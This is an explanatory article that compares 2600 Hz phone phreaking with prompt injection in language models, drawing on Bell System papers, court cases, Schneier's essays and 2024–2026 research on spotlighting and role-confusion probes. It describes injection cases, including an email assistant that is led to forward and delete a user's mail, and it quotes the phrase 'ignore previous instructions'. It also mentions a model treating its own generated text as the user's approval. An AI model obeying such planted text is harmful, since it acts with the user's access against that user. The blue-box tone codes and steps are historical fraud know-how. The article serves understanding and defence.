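# The 2600 Hz tone of phone phreaking as an analogy for prompt injection

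## How could a whistle take control of a telephone line?

Phone phreaking was the practice of exploring the telephone network, and often calling for free, by imitating the network's control signals. It flourished in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s, when AT&T's long-distance network used in-band signaling, which sent control signals over the same channel and in the same frequency range as callers' voices. A caller who produced a steady tone of 2600 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) could make distant switching equipment drop a call, then place another with a few more tones.

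Large language models have a similar weakness, as the security writer Bruce Schneier argued in 2024. A model produces a continuation of the text it is given, which it reads as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words), whether the text comes from its user or from a web page it is reading for the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text that the model then follows as an instruction. The telephone companies eventually changed to out-of-band signaling, which sends control signals by a path that the user's voice or data cannot reach. A central question in the comparison is whether language models could do the same.

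### Why the signals traveled with the voice

A trunk is a circuit between two telephone switching offices, unlike the line from a home to its local office. The office at the calling end had to signal that it was taking the trunk, which number the caller wanted and, later, that the call was over. The far office had to signal when somebody answered, because charging started then. Over short distances, the offices sent these signals using direct current on the copper wires. Many long-distance trunks had no path for direct current because they ran over carrier systems, which combine many conversations on one cable or radio link. But every trunk could carry sound in the range of the human voice.

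*Signaling Systems for Control of Telephone Switching* (Breen and Dahlbom, 1960), published in the journal of the Bell System (AT&T and its associated telephone companies), describes the trade-offs of in-band signaling. With this method, "signaling can be accomplished if talking is possible". The amplifiers that boosted the voice along the way also boosted the signals. If a voice channel failed, engineers could switch to another and the signaling moved with it. Signaling equipment was needed only at the two ends of the trunk, however many sections lay between. The drawback was that noise, or the voice itself, might imitate a signal.

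Some of the Bell System's carrier systems used an out-of-band control tone at 3700 Hz, just above the voice band, where speech could not disturb it. The signaling devices also cost less than the in-band kind. But out-of-band signaling used extra bandwidth, needed filters, and made it harder to patch one circuit in for another. A fault could also leave a trunk able to carry signals but not speech. For the carrier systems it expected to install in large numbers on shorter routes, the Bell System chose to return to in-band tones, which shared the voice path. Common-channel signaling, in which a separate data link carries the control messages for many trunks, came later.

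### A tone for "idle", pairs of tones for digits

Each office signaled that a trunk was free by sending a steady tone, and that it was in use by sending none. Weaver and Newell (1954), in *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling*, explain that the tone meant "idle" because it shared a path with voice, and a tone that meant "in use" would have sounded through every conversation.

The first version used 1600 Hz, because some circuits left over from the Second World War cut off everything above about 1750 Hz. Once those circuits were gone, the engineers moved the tone up to 2600 Hz, where speech has much less energy.

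While a trunk was idle, the offices at both ends sent a 2600 Hz tone. To start an ordinary call, the near office removed its tone. Equipment at the far end detected the loss and requested a register, a device that stores incoming digits. The far office removed its own tone while it waited for the register and restored it when the register was ready, which signaled the near office to send the number. When the called person answered, the far office removed its tone again, leaving only the conversation on the line. At the end of the call, the tone returned and the equipment released the connection.

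The digits usually went as multifrequency (MF) tones. Each was a short burst of two tones at once, from a set of six spaced 200 Hz apart. A pair known as KP opened the receiver at the far end, and another, ST, marked the end of the number. Breen and Dahlbom printed the whole code:

| Signal | Tones (Hz) | Signal | Tones (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 + 900 | 7 | 700 + 1500 |
| 2 | 700 + 1100 | 8 | 900 + 1500 |
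| 3 | 900 + 1100 | 9 | 1100 + 1500 |
| 4 | 700 + 1300 | 0 | 1300 + 1500 |
| 5 | 900 + 1300 | KP (start) | 1100 + 1700 |
| 6 | 1100 + 1300 | ST (end) | 1500 + 1700 |

The receiver rejected a digit if it detected more or fewer than two tones. This check guarded against errors, but any correctly formed pair of tones passed, regardless of who had made it.

These tones differ from those of a push-button phone, and customers had no reason to produce them. A customer's telephone signaled only to the local office, which generated its own signals for the trunk; Breen and Dahlbom describe the office as a buffer between the two systems. The buffer worked while the customer was dialing, but once the office had connected the customer's line to a trunk, any sound in the voice band that entered the mouthpiece went down the trunk, including control tones.

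### A call from Las Vegas to Los Angeles

A blue box was a device that imitated the 2600 Hz tone and the MF tones. In *John Thomas Draper*, which draws on Phil Lapsley's history of phreaking, *Exploding the Phone*, the security blogger jericho credits the first one to Ralph Barclay, an 18-year-old who read Breen and Dahlbom's article soon after it came out. Barclay built a small unpainted box over a weekend, found that he needed MF tones as well, and put the second version in a metal case that happened to be blue.

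One blue-box call is on record in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Frank Victor Scaramuzzo* (1974), in which a federal appeals court upheld a fraud conviction. The caller, in Las Vegas, dialed a toll-free American Express number in Phoenix and diverted the call to Los Angeles. The court gave the route and no more. A California appeal opinion about calls made in 1973, by Potter, in *People v. Mahoney*, gives the order of the signals, and the Bell papers supply what the equipment did with them. Together they yield these steps:

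1. The caller dials the 800 number. The local office stores that number for billing, and the network sets up a connection over a long-distance trunk.
2. While the number is ringing, the caller holds the blue box to the mouthpiece and plays 2600 Hz. The tone travels down the trunk as speech would. At the far end, tone means "idle", so the office there drops the onward connection to American Express. The near office goes by the caller's switchhook, the switch under the handset. The caller has not hung up, so the near office keeps the trunk.
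3. The caller stops the tone. A tone that disappears from an idle trunk announces a new call, and the far office connects a register to receive the number.
4. The caller plays KP and then the digits. For Los Angeles, whose area code was 213, they would begin with 700 + 1100 Hz, 700 + 900 Hz and 900 + 1100 Hz.
5. The caller plays ST. The far office routes the call to Los Angeles exactly as it would route a call that another office had sent.
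6. Somebody in Los Angeles answers. The answer signal travels back to the local office, whose billing equipment logs a completed call and its length against the only number it holds, the toll-free one. The caller pays nothing.

The records in *Mahoney* show that the billing equipment did not record the second call. In about ten weeks the defendant's telephone placed 134 calls to 800 numbers, 120 of them to a single number in Oklahoma. The printout listed all 120 as answered, with conversations of one to several minutes, although the Oklahoma number was not in service. The first call did not have to be free. The FBI (1987), in a bulletin for police officers, mentions long-distance directory inquiries and short, cheap toll calls as alternatives.

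The journalist Ron Rosenbaum watched a demonstration of a blue box for *Esquire* in 1971. *The Blue Box Is Introduced*, The Stacks Reader's reprint of his account, describes what the caller heard. The box had one silver button and twelve black ones, which fits a 2600 Hz tone plus ten digits, KP and ST. When its owner pressed the silver button, the ringing stopped, the line hiccuped and buzzed, and then only soft white noise remained. Nothing more would happen until the far office received digits.

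On a trunk that used multifrequency (MF) signaling, the 2600 Hz tone only reset the trunk, and the caller then needed MF tones to route a new call. Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple, learned this in 1971, according to an extract from Lapsley's book in Salon (2013). They had recorded the MF tone pairs on tape from a cheap generator. When they called directory information and played 2600 Hz, they heard the trunk disconnect, but the taped MF tones had no effect. Wozniak concluded that the generator was not accurate enough.

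Some older switching equipment, however, could not take MF tones and received each digit as a train of pulses, as from a rotary dial. On a long-distance trunk those pulses were bursts of 2600 Hz, three bursts for a 3. A caller on such a trunk could in principle take control of the line and dial a number using only that tone, switched on and off with good timing.

### Talk-off and the guard circuit

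Bell's engineers had worried about false tones from the start, though they were thinking of accidental ones. The receiver that detected the tone had to stay connected to the voice channel throughout a conversation, because the tone's return ended the call. Newell and Weaver (1951), in *Single-Frequency Signaling System for Supervision and Dialing over Long-Distance Telephone Trunks*, therefore had to design a receiver that ignored speech. Engineers used the term "talk-off" for failures in which the receiver registered ordinary speech as the control tone and cut off the call.

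The receivers' main protection against mistaking speech for a signal was the guard circuit, which relied on speech spreading its energy over many frequencies at once. The receiver turned the energy in a narrow band around the signaling frequency into one voltage, and the energy in nearly all the rest of the voice band into a second voltage that opposed the first. It registered a tone only if the signaling voltage exceeded the opposing voltage by enough and for long enough, which in the 2600 Hz design was about 50 milliseconds during a conversation. Newell and Weaver reported fewer than one false operation per 1,000 conversations in the older 1600 Hz system, where telling speech from a tone was harder.

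Weaver and Newell tested how frequency affected false signals by connecting receivers tuned to five frequencies, from 800 to 2600 Hz, to working trunks out of New York. The number of false signals fell rapidly as the frequency rose. At 2600 Hz, more than 90 percent of the remaining false signals came from one vowel, the long "e" in "feet". This vowel can have a strong high-frequency component and very little energy in the middle of the band, where the guard circuit would have detected it.

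In another series of observations, Bell's engineers tried to trace each of 69 false signals on 2600 Hz receivers to its cause. Speech accounted for 48 and circuit disturbances for 10. They attributed two to an "adult whistle". So by 1954 they had recorded a whistle operating the equipment and classed it as a nuisance.

The guard circuit gave no protection against a deliberate tone. A pure 2600 Hz tone has no energy elsewhere in the band, so nothing opposed it, and a purer tone triggered the receiver more reliably. About a fifth of a second after the receiver operated, it switched the guard off so that bursts of line noise would not release it, which also made the caller's task easier. The circuit measured the frequencies in a sound but could not detect where the sound came from, and a tone from a caller's mouthpiece was electrically the same as one from the office's oscillator.

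A later improvement had much the same limit. Leonard (1967), in *Elimination of talk-off in in-band signaling systems*, a patent filed in 1963, reports complaints that birds, bells and chimes near the telephone had disconnected people. Leonard added a filter at the sending end that weakened any 2600 Hz sound from the customer's line by about 10 decibels, a factor of ten in power, before the office added its own tone. With a chime or a vowel, the sound's other frequencies would then outweigh the 2600 Hz part. A pure tone would still have had no other frequencies to outweigh it, and it seems likely that a caller could have made up the loss by playing it louder, though the patent does not discuss deliberate attempts.

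### Who found the whistle

Joe Engressia needed no equipment because he could whistle the tone himself. According to Radiolab's *Long Distance*, he was a blind seven-year-old in the mid-1950s when he heard a high tone in the background while idly dialing and started whistling along with it. He later learned the network's other sounds and became a central figure among the phreaks.

In passages that jericho quotes in a second post, *John Thomas Draper*, Lapsley writes that Sid Bernay, a phreak in Los Angeles, discovered that a toy whistle from a box of Cap'n Crunch cereal gave a clean 2600 Hz if one covered one of its holes. The discovery is popularly credited to John Draper, who took up the whistle several years later. Draper, a former Air Force technician, came to phreaking through friends who were already playing MF tones on an electronic organ. He built them a blue box in 1969, some eight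 years after Barclay's, and joined their trips to airport pay phones with the cereal whistles. In the late summer of 1970, while talking with Engressia about the whistle, he decided to call himself Captain Crunch.

Draper's nickname and a series of convictions strengthened his association with the whistle. By 1978, *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article by Gum and Oxford in AT&T's magazine, was introducing him as a phreak leader who had used a cereal-box whistle to break into the network and make free calls. He had used one, but on an MF trunk the whistle could only clear the line, and he would still have needed the blue box or the organ to call anybody.

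## What ended the attack, and how complete was the fix?

The blue box stopped working when telephone offices stopped taking commands from the voice path. The Bell System found its first blue box in 1961 but did not open its first link for common-channel signaling until 1976, and it needed more years to convert the network. In the meantime, it tried to filter the tone, detect the calls and prosecute the callers.

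### Filters, detectors and prosecutions

There is little evidence of large-scale filtering. Phreak FM (2025), an unsigned history of phreaking, reports that the Bell System filtered 2600 Hz out of certain sections of the network. Such a filter, like Leonard's filter against talk-off, had to act before the office added its own tone, or it would have blocked the company's signals too. To stop the tone everywhere, the company would have needed a filter on every path from a customer into an in-band trunk.

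Bell Laboratories began developing automatic test units for trunks in the early 1960s, according to Gum and Oxford, and the results showed widespread illegal calling. One monitoring project, Greenstar, eventually tapped about 33 million calls, according to the summary of Lapsley's book in Exploding the Phone's *News, Updates, and Events*.

*Method and Apparatus for Detecting Irregular Telephone Calls* (Keys and Ratti, 1982), a patent for Bell's manufacturing company, describes how such equipment could recognize a blue box. The simplest method was to put tone detectors at a point in the speech path where control tones should never appear. Another method used the wink, a brief signal that an office returns when it is ready for digits. In a blue-box call, the far office winks a second time, when the billing office is expecting an answer signal. The billing office could then connect a receiver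 and record the caller's MF tones.

Both methods needed many receivers. Keys and Ratti proposed timing the call instead. Honest callers soon hang up if nobody answers, so a caller who stayed on the trunk long after an unexpected wink was suspect. The equipment recorded the lines involved in such calls.

By 1987 a switch could detect and respond to suspected blue box fraud during the call. Northern Telecom's *Blue Box Fraud Detection* (1987), a manual for telephone companies, describes a switch that responded to the extra wink by connecting a spare MF receiver for up to 35 seconds. If digits arrived, the company could cut the call off, or let it continue and bill the caller for the number actually reached. The feature missed callers who dialed with pulses of 2600 Hz, because the receiver recognized only MF digits. It also did not cover trunks to operator positions.

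Detection identified a telephone line, but prosecutors had to show who was using it. Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991) reprints testimony on this problem from the National Wiretap Commission's hearings in the 1970s. Between April and October 1973, the telephone company in Las Vegas gave the FBI about 32 suspect numbers. Five cases led to indictments, and federal prosecutors declined seven others. In one of the declined cases, a man had built a box that his wife used once a week to call her mother in Miami.

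Federal law did not prohibit owning a blue box, so investigators tried to arrive while the caller was using it or within minutes. Agents waited near the house with a search warrant. When the telephone company detected the box in use, a technician called FBI agent Michael Simon, who radioed the waiting agents. Simon, who had spent ten years in Chicago, thought this would be almost impossible in a big city. An AT&T lawyer said the Bell System had about a thousand cases in a decade.

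Enforcement later picked up. Gum and Oxford report 160 arrests and 144 convictions for using such devices in 1976. But Kleinfield reported in 1978, in *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system*, that callers who used pay phones and kept their calls short were still hard to catch. In New York, three people sold blue-box calls to more than 300 customers. The phone company detected the calls and billed the customers, but it never caught the sellers.

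Estimates of the losses vary widely. AT&T put its losses from all toll fraud in 1977 at about $27 million, including false credit-card numbers and calls billed to strangers. Provable losses from electronic devices were about $1 million a year, though Gum and Oxford said the real figure might be many times greater. Rosenbaum, who had described the blue box in *Esquire*, told Nieman Storyboard that an internal company memo estimated losses from phreaking at $50 million a year. Even $50 million would have been less than 0.3 percent of AT&T's 1977 toll revenue, which Kleinfield gives as $18 billion.

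### A separate link for the commands

In 1922 the Bell System began a trial of common-channel signaling, using equipment that carried the signals for 30 trunks on one telegraph circuit. Trunks between New York and Philadelphia used it through the 1940s, but the mechanical parts were expensive to maintain and few routes had enough trunks to justify the cost.

The version that defeated the blue box was Common Channel Interoffice Signaling (CCIS), which connected the computers controlling the switching offices. Dahlbom and Ryan (1978), in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, explain its design. Dahlbom had also co-written the 1960 article that Barclay read before he built his box. With CCIS, a call between two offices went as follows:

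1. The near office's computer chooses a free trunk and composes a message. The first part contains a 13-bit label that identifies the trunk, out of a possible 8,192. The rest contains routing information and the called number.
2. The computer sends the message over the data link at 2,400 bits per second, in units of 28 bits. Eight bits in each unit are check bits. If they reveal an error, the near office sends the message again.
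3. The far office's computer takes the number from the message and connects the labeled trunk onward.
4. When the called person answers, the far office sends a short message with the same trunk label. The offices also use the data link to end the call.

If a caller played 2600 Hz into such a trunk, the person at the other end would hear it, but neither office had a receiver on the voice path that would respond to the tone as a command.

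With CCIS, the offices had to test the voice path separately. Before the change, digits traveled over the trunk, so their arrival proved that it could carry sound.

The data link was often an ordinary voice-bandwidth channel with a modem at each end. It was secure against callers because it ran permanently between offices and no customer could dial into it. Small groups of trunks did not justify their own links, so their messages went through a signaling network with two relay points in each of ten regions.

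### Why the Bell System changed, and how long it took

Judging by what Bell's engineers published, fraud was a secondary motive for CCIS. In their introduction to the journal issue containing Dahlbom and Ryan's article, Ritchie and Menard list four limitations of the in-band system. The first was speed. Signaling took one or two seconds per link, and a call over several links could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect. They expected CCIS to reduce this to about two seconds once it reached the local offices. The second was capacity, since the tones conveyed little beyond the called number and the state of the trunk. CCIS could send more, such as the caller's number, which made new services possible. The third was vulnerability to interference and fraud, and fraud is mentioned only there. The fourth was the cost of signaling equipment at both ends of every voice channel.

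Engineers had known about the limitations of the existing signaling for years but had found no practical replacement that suited electromechanical switches, in which the company had invested heavily. They stepped up their studies in the early 1960s because the coming electronic switches would need faster signaling. Looking back on CCIS in *Stored Program Controlled Network*, Andrews and Martersteck (1982) cite speed, cost, reliability and more flexible control of calls.

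Fraud may still have mattered more than these papers suggest. Rosenbaum recalled that the company was not eager to reveal how vulnerable the network was, so its engineers had a reason to say little in print. Kleinfield reported that AT&T also feared losses would grow to hundreds of millions of dollars if it relaxed its efforts against fraud. But the known losses look too small to justify a new national signaling system, and the gains in speed and capacity would have justified one even without blue boxes.

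The first CCIS link opened in May 1976 between Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago. The Bell System planned to cover about 80 percent of the trunks between its long-distance offices by 1985 and to start extending CCIS to local offices in the early 1980s. The successor to CCIS was Signaling System 7 (SS7), which *Control Signaling in a Military Switching Environment* (Linfield, 1979) listed as a proposal. Telephone companies introduced SS7 during the 1980s, and many local carriers were using it by 1996.

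During the transition, a blue box could work if even one trunk on a call's route used in-band signaling. Northern Telecom's 1987 manual shows that telephone companies still had such trunks and needed to guard them. MF signaling remained in limited use in the United States and Canada until the early 2000s, according to Telephone World.

### What stayed on the voice line

Signaling left the voice path only on the trunks between switches, though popular accounts sometimes give the impression that all of it did. A push-button phone at home still sent its dialing tones to the local office over the same wires as the voice.

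This did not reopen the old attack. A local office connects a digit receiver to the line when the caller picks up the handset and disconnects it once the number is complete, so tones the caller plays during the conversation have no effect on the switch. Long-distance offices had also attached their digit registers only while a number was arriving. In-band trunks were vulnerable because their 2600 Hz receiver stayed connected throughout the call and could make the office attach a register again. A home line had no such tone, because the local office detected a hang-up from the direct current in the wires, which no sound could imitate. A caller also had nothing to gain by forging dialing tones, since the tones only requested a call that the office would bill to that line.

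A pay phone signaled each deposited coin with tones on the voice path, and a device called a red box imitated them. Callers had a reason to forge these tones, because the telephone company treated them as evidence of payment. CCIS changed the signaling between offices but not the pay phone's own line, so coin tones could still be forged for as long as companies relied on them and callers could play sounds into that line.

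Fraud also moved to customers' own equipment. Verizon's *First Anniversary Of Alliance To Outfox Phone Fraud Is Celebrated*, a 1996 announcement, forecast that businesses would lose $1.5 billion to such fraud that year. Thieves commonly got into a company's private exchange through its remote-access feature, stole the access code and sold calls at the company's expense. The exchange accepted the code from anyone who had it, and separate signaling between telephone offices could not prevent that.

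### Who could send commands on the new network

Separate signaling kept callers away from the commands, but it did not verify that a command came from a legitimate office. The check bits in CCIS messages caught transmission errors, but an intruder on the link could have computed them as easily as an office could. SS7 also has no way to authenticate a message's sender, and it cannot detect alterations or encrypt the contents. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, explains in *Bad Connection* (April 2026) that SS7's designers assumed a trusted community of operators.

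That assumption was easier to defend when a few telephone companies ran the network. More than a thousand mobile operators now exchange signaling messages so that their customers can use their phones abroad, and some operators lease access to other companies. A network has to know roughly where a phone is to deliver calls and texts to it, so requests for a phone's location are a normal part of the traffic, and anyone with access can send one. The privacy group EPIC (2024) lists other abuses that SS7's weaknesses permit, including intercepting text messages and eavesdropping on calls.

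Citizen Lab documented a November 2024 attempt to locate a well-known company executive, in which the attackers sent location requests through several 3G and 4G networks. It suspects a commercial surveillance company but does not name the client. The inquiry that followed uncovered a second campaign, with more than 15,000 location-tracking attempts since 2022, according to CyberInsider. In that campaign the attackers also sent a text message with hidden commands meant to make the phone's SIM card report its location. This was closer to the old in-band attack because the commands arrived by the same route as ordinary texts.

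Some tracking has succeeded. The Intercept (2023) describes an earlier Citizen Lab finding that somebody, probably a state, had been locating Saudi phone users traveling in the United States about every 11 minutes.

Operators have installed firewalls to block suspicious requests, but Citizen Lab found that operators had been slow to deploy them and that the firewalls gave limited protection against attackers who combined 3G and 4G methods. Diameter, the protocol that replaced SS7 for 4G roaming, supports authentication and encryption, but operators have largely failed to turn them on.

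US regulators have pressed the carriers on this, with little lasting effect. In March 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked them to report any misuse of SS7 and Diameter since 2018, according to *Maybe the Phone System Surveillance Vulnerabilities Will Be Fixed* (Schneier on Security, 2024). The three largest carriers answered that their firewalls were working perfectly and that they needed no audits, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Kevin Briggs, a telecommunications expert at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, disagreed and described reports of attackers tracking specific people.

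In January 2025, the FCC issued a broader ruling on network security after Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into at least eight telecommunications companies. The ruling would have let the FCC fine carriers that failed to secure their networks. In a statement quoted in PhoneArena's *AT&T, T-Mobile, and Verizon users will be uneasy*, FCC chairman Brendan Carr announced the ruling's reversal in October and pointed instead to steps carriers had taken to strengthen their own defenses. By December the FCC had rescinded the ruling as unlawful and ineffective, according to BGR's *AT&T, Verizon, And T-Mobile Customers Should Be Worried About The FCC's Ruling*.

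## How closely does prompt injection match the telephone attack?

Bruce Schneier argued for the comparison in a short essay of May 2024, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*. Laid out as premises and conclusions, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The old telephone network carried commands and voices on one channel. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but none of this removed the general weakness.
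2. The attack ended when the network gave commands a channel of their own.
3. A language model also takes in commands and data together, so text that arrives as data can work as a command.
4. Developers can therefore block each prompt injection once they know of it, but they cannot block the whole class while the mixing continues.
5. Nobody can split a model's data from its commands as the telephone companies did, because a model is useful precisely when its input changes what it does.
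6. Defenses will therefore stay piecemeal, and people should limit what they trust a model to do.

His main example is an assistant that handles somebody's email. An attacker sends it a message with instructions to forward the three most interesting recent emails to the attacker, then delete those emails and the message itself, and the assistant complies.

The fifth premise is a limit that Schneier himself places on the comparison. A trunk could carry a conversation without any equipment understanding it, so engineers could move the commands elsewhere and leave the voice on the trunk. An email assistant has to read the email and base its reply on the contents. Schneier overstates the point by calling models self-modifying, since a model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, do not change during use.

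The premise also supports less than Schneier concludes from it. An assistant has to be open to influence from an email, but it can be influenced without obeying, just as a secretary can report that a letter demands money without paying. Medo, a commenter on the essay, argued that because ordinary software assembles the model's input, it can label each piece by source before the model reads anything. Another commenter replied that labels would only move the problem. Much depends on whether models can learn to go by such labels, and Schneier expected that some researcher would eventually separate the data and control paths.

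### Microsoft's version of the comparison

Two months before Schneier's essay, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft drew on the same telephone history in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). They thought the model's case was worse than the telephone's. The telephone network kept its control tones at their own frequencies, they argued, while a model's commands and data share the same "frequency space" because the model treats all tokens roughly alike.

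Their partial remedy, spotlighting, alters untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. They tried three methods:

- Delimiting puts a marker at the beginning and end of a document.
- Datamarking repeats a marker all through the document, for example by replacing every space with a caret.
- Encoding rewrites the whole document in a code such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Capable models can read it directly.

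In each case the developer's instructions explain the marking and tell the model to obey nothing inside it.

The team tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a variation on one simple attack, an order to drop the task and answer with a single keyword. An attack succeeded only if it took over the answer, so a summary that mentioned the instruction did not count. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents without any defense, 50 to 60 percent of the attacks succeeded. A warning in the instructions barely helped. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to about 3 percent, and encoding cut it to zero. On a question-answering task, the rate was 8 percent with datamarking and 1.8 percent with encoding. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo often misread the encoded text and did its ordinary tasks badly, while GPT-4 handled encoded text much better.

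These figures come from models that date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody adapted the attacks to the defenses. Hines and colleagues noted that an attacker who knew the delimiters could include them in the injected text, and they suggested using a new random marker for each request. With *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, there are *N*^*k* possible markers, so five characters from a set of 20 would give a guesser one chance in 3.2 million. The Bell System's code had no such protection, because it was the same on every call and anyone could look it up in a journal.

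The 2600 Hz tone lay inside the voice band, and ordinary speech sometimes imitated it, causing false signals known as talk-off. Hines and colleagues' statement that control tones used high frequencies that "would never overlap with human speech" is therefore wrong about this tone, though it fits the 3700 Hz tone on some carrier systems. Weaver and Newell found that women's voices produced nearly all of the false signals that came from vowels. In a receiver tuned to 800 Hz, the "o" of "hole" accounted for about half.

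So the two cases were closer than the Microsoft team supposed. The team still seems right that the model's case is worse, but for a different reason. Ordinary speech seldom contains a nearly pure 2600 Hz tone, so a guard circuit could reject almost every innocent sound, whereas ordinary email is full of requests. In an example from Hines and colleagues, the same request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account is harmless when the user types it and an attack when it appears in a document.

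### Where the attacks line up

The shared channel is the closest match. *A Theory of Prompt Injection* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows that a model in the middle of a conversation receives one continuous string containing the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any web pages it has fetched, and its own earlier reasoning and replies. If anything, the model is more exposed than the telephone network was, because it has only this string and its weights. A local telephone office kept the dialed number in its own equipment, where a caller's tones could not alter it.

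The forged signal matches less well. A blue box sent a fixed code, and correct tones worked on any trunk that used them. Prompt injection has no fixed code. Many wordings might work, but none is certain to. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked half the time in testing.

The attacker's relationship to the victim can also differ. A phreak was a customer cheating the telephone company, much like the person in another of Schneier's examples who got a car dealership's chatbot to sell a car for $1. In the email example, the attacker is outside the conversation and the user is the victim, because the planted command runs with the user's access. The equivalent telephone attack would be for the person receiving a call to whistle the tone and run up charges on the caller's bill.

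Accidental triggering has a clear counterpart in prompt injection. Hines and colleagues call it "accidental" injection when a model acts on instructions written for a human reader. Ye and colleagues describe a case with no outside text at all, in which Anthropic's model Claude generates a sentence that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as one. An agent that needs the user's permission before it acts could then, in effect, approve its own request. *Elimination of talk-off in in-band signaling systems* describes a similar problem in the telephone network, where echoes inside a trunk sometimes strengthened the sound at the signaling frequency enough to disconnect a call.

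Patching one attack at a time is harder with models than it was with telephones. The Bell System could in principle have filtered 2600 Hz out of every customer's line, but nobody can list every way to phrase a command. For this reason, David C warns developers against using lists of banned phrases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

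### The tags that users cannot forge

A model's closest equivalent to a control tone is the role tag, a marker that software places in the input to show whether the text after it comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. Tags began as a formatting trick. In 2020, GPT-3 users typed labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" themselves, because the model might otherwise answer a question with another question. With ChatGPT in 2022, software began adding the labels as special tokens. If a user now types something that looks like a tag, the provider's software can break it up into ordinary characters before the model receives it.

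Providers thus filter all input to their models, whereas the Bell System never managed to put a filter on every telephone. This filtering should have ended prompt injection if it worked as the blue box did, but Ye and colleagues cite a May 2026 test in which automated attacks still succeeded 11 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 percent against GPT-5.4.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), the paper behind their essay, offers an explanation. To measure which role a model internally assigns to text, Ye and colleagues took 1,250 passages of ordinary web text per model and wrapped identical copies of each in five different tags: system (the developer's instructions), user, reasoning, assistant (the model's reply) and tool. They used identical text because a classifier trained on real conversations might learn the style instead of the tag, since text inside user tags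 also reads like something a user would write.

They then recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes at each token. From these, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the tag surrounding each token. Since the copies differed only in their tags, the probe could learn only how the tags affect the activations. For each token, it outputs a set of probabilities, such as P(reasoning | *h*), where *h* is the activations at that token.

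The team applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning scored 85 percent on average as reasoning, while the user's text scored 3 percent and the model's replies 5 percent. When the team removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83 percent, although the score should have collapsed because the probe had learned only the effect of tags. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85 percent as reasoning and only 2 percent as user text.

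Writing style evidently produces the same internal signal in the model as the tag does, and when the two conflict, style has the stronger effect. The result also held for users' messages, which the team took from 200 real conversations and placed inside tool tags, where a command hidden in a web page would appear. Across four open models, the probes still gave these messages an average score of 76 to 88 percent as user text, and never more than 20 percent as tool output. Ye and colleagues compare this to guessing a stranger's profession from speech and clothes instead of checking an ID.

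These scores also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the command stayed the same and only the text around it varied. The success rate was 2 percent where the command scored lowest as user text and 70 percent where it scored highest. In a separate experiment, the team reworded attacks that resembled a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the style. The success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent, which is better evidence that style is one cause of success.

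The main mismatch with the telephone is that the far office needed a 2600 Hz tone, though it would obey anybody's. A model may follow a command that comes with no forged signal, even one under a genuine tag marking it as outside data. When Schneier linked to this research in June 2026, in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, a reader named John objected that the tags themselves look like in-band signaling. The tags do travel in the same stream as everything else, but attackers don't need to forge them.

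The evidence is limited because Ye and colleagues probed only four models, which had 20 to 120 billion parameters. They also report that leading closed models now mostly resist the attack based on imitated reasoning, though apparently by treating their own reasoning as suspect and not by reading the tags correctly.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested an adapted role probe on two newer open models, using 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless inputs. They measured how often the probe scored a random attack above a random harmless input, where chance would give 50 percent. The figures for the two models were 82 and 80 percent for successful attacks, and 63 and 76 percent for failed ones. The higher figures for successful attacks fit the theory, though only weakly for the second model, and the probe measured resemblance to the developer's text, not the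 user's. Measuring how far the model's attention shifted away from the user's task identified successful attacks better, at 95 and 89 percent, so confusion about the speaker is probably only part of the explanation.

### A switch or a gullible employee?

A system that judges speakers by their manner is more like a person than a telephone switch. OpenAI prefers the comparison to a person. Its *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack as a type of social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up money or access, and likens it to phishing. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

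A reader named Bob raised the same idea on the day Schneier posted his 2024 essay. Schneier had asked whether anyone could trust an email assistant that an outsider could trick. Bob asked the same about a human assistant, and suggested that the technology only had to be about as good as people. Schneier replied that it also matters whether people and machines make the same kinds of mistakes. People have had millennia to learn how human assistants go wrong. Another reader, Jay, thought a human assistant who received the attacker's email would at worst ask the boss to confirm.

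Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan developed this difference in January 2026, in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*. In their example, a drive-through customer orders a burger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. They attribute the worker's refusal to instinct, social experience, job training and a reflex to stop when something seems off. They concede that these defenses can fail, as when a scammer posing as a police officer on the phone persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search employees. But that scam took a long call, and they think current models fall for flattery or false urgency that would not fool a third-grader.

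Their essay is less clear about whether a cure exists. They call prompt injection an "unsolvable problem" but concede that nobody knows whether a model that takes commands and untrusted text through one channel could ever be immune. Schneier had grown more pessimistic since 2024. In August 2025, in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, he wrote that no agent was secure against these attacks. That October, in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, he and Raghavan suggested that the problem might have no solution in today's models, because no mechanism marks a token's privileges. Role tags are meant to do this, but models do not reliably follow them.

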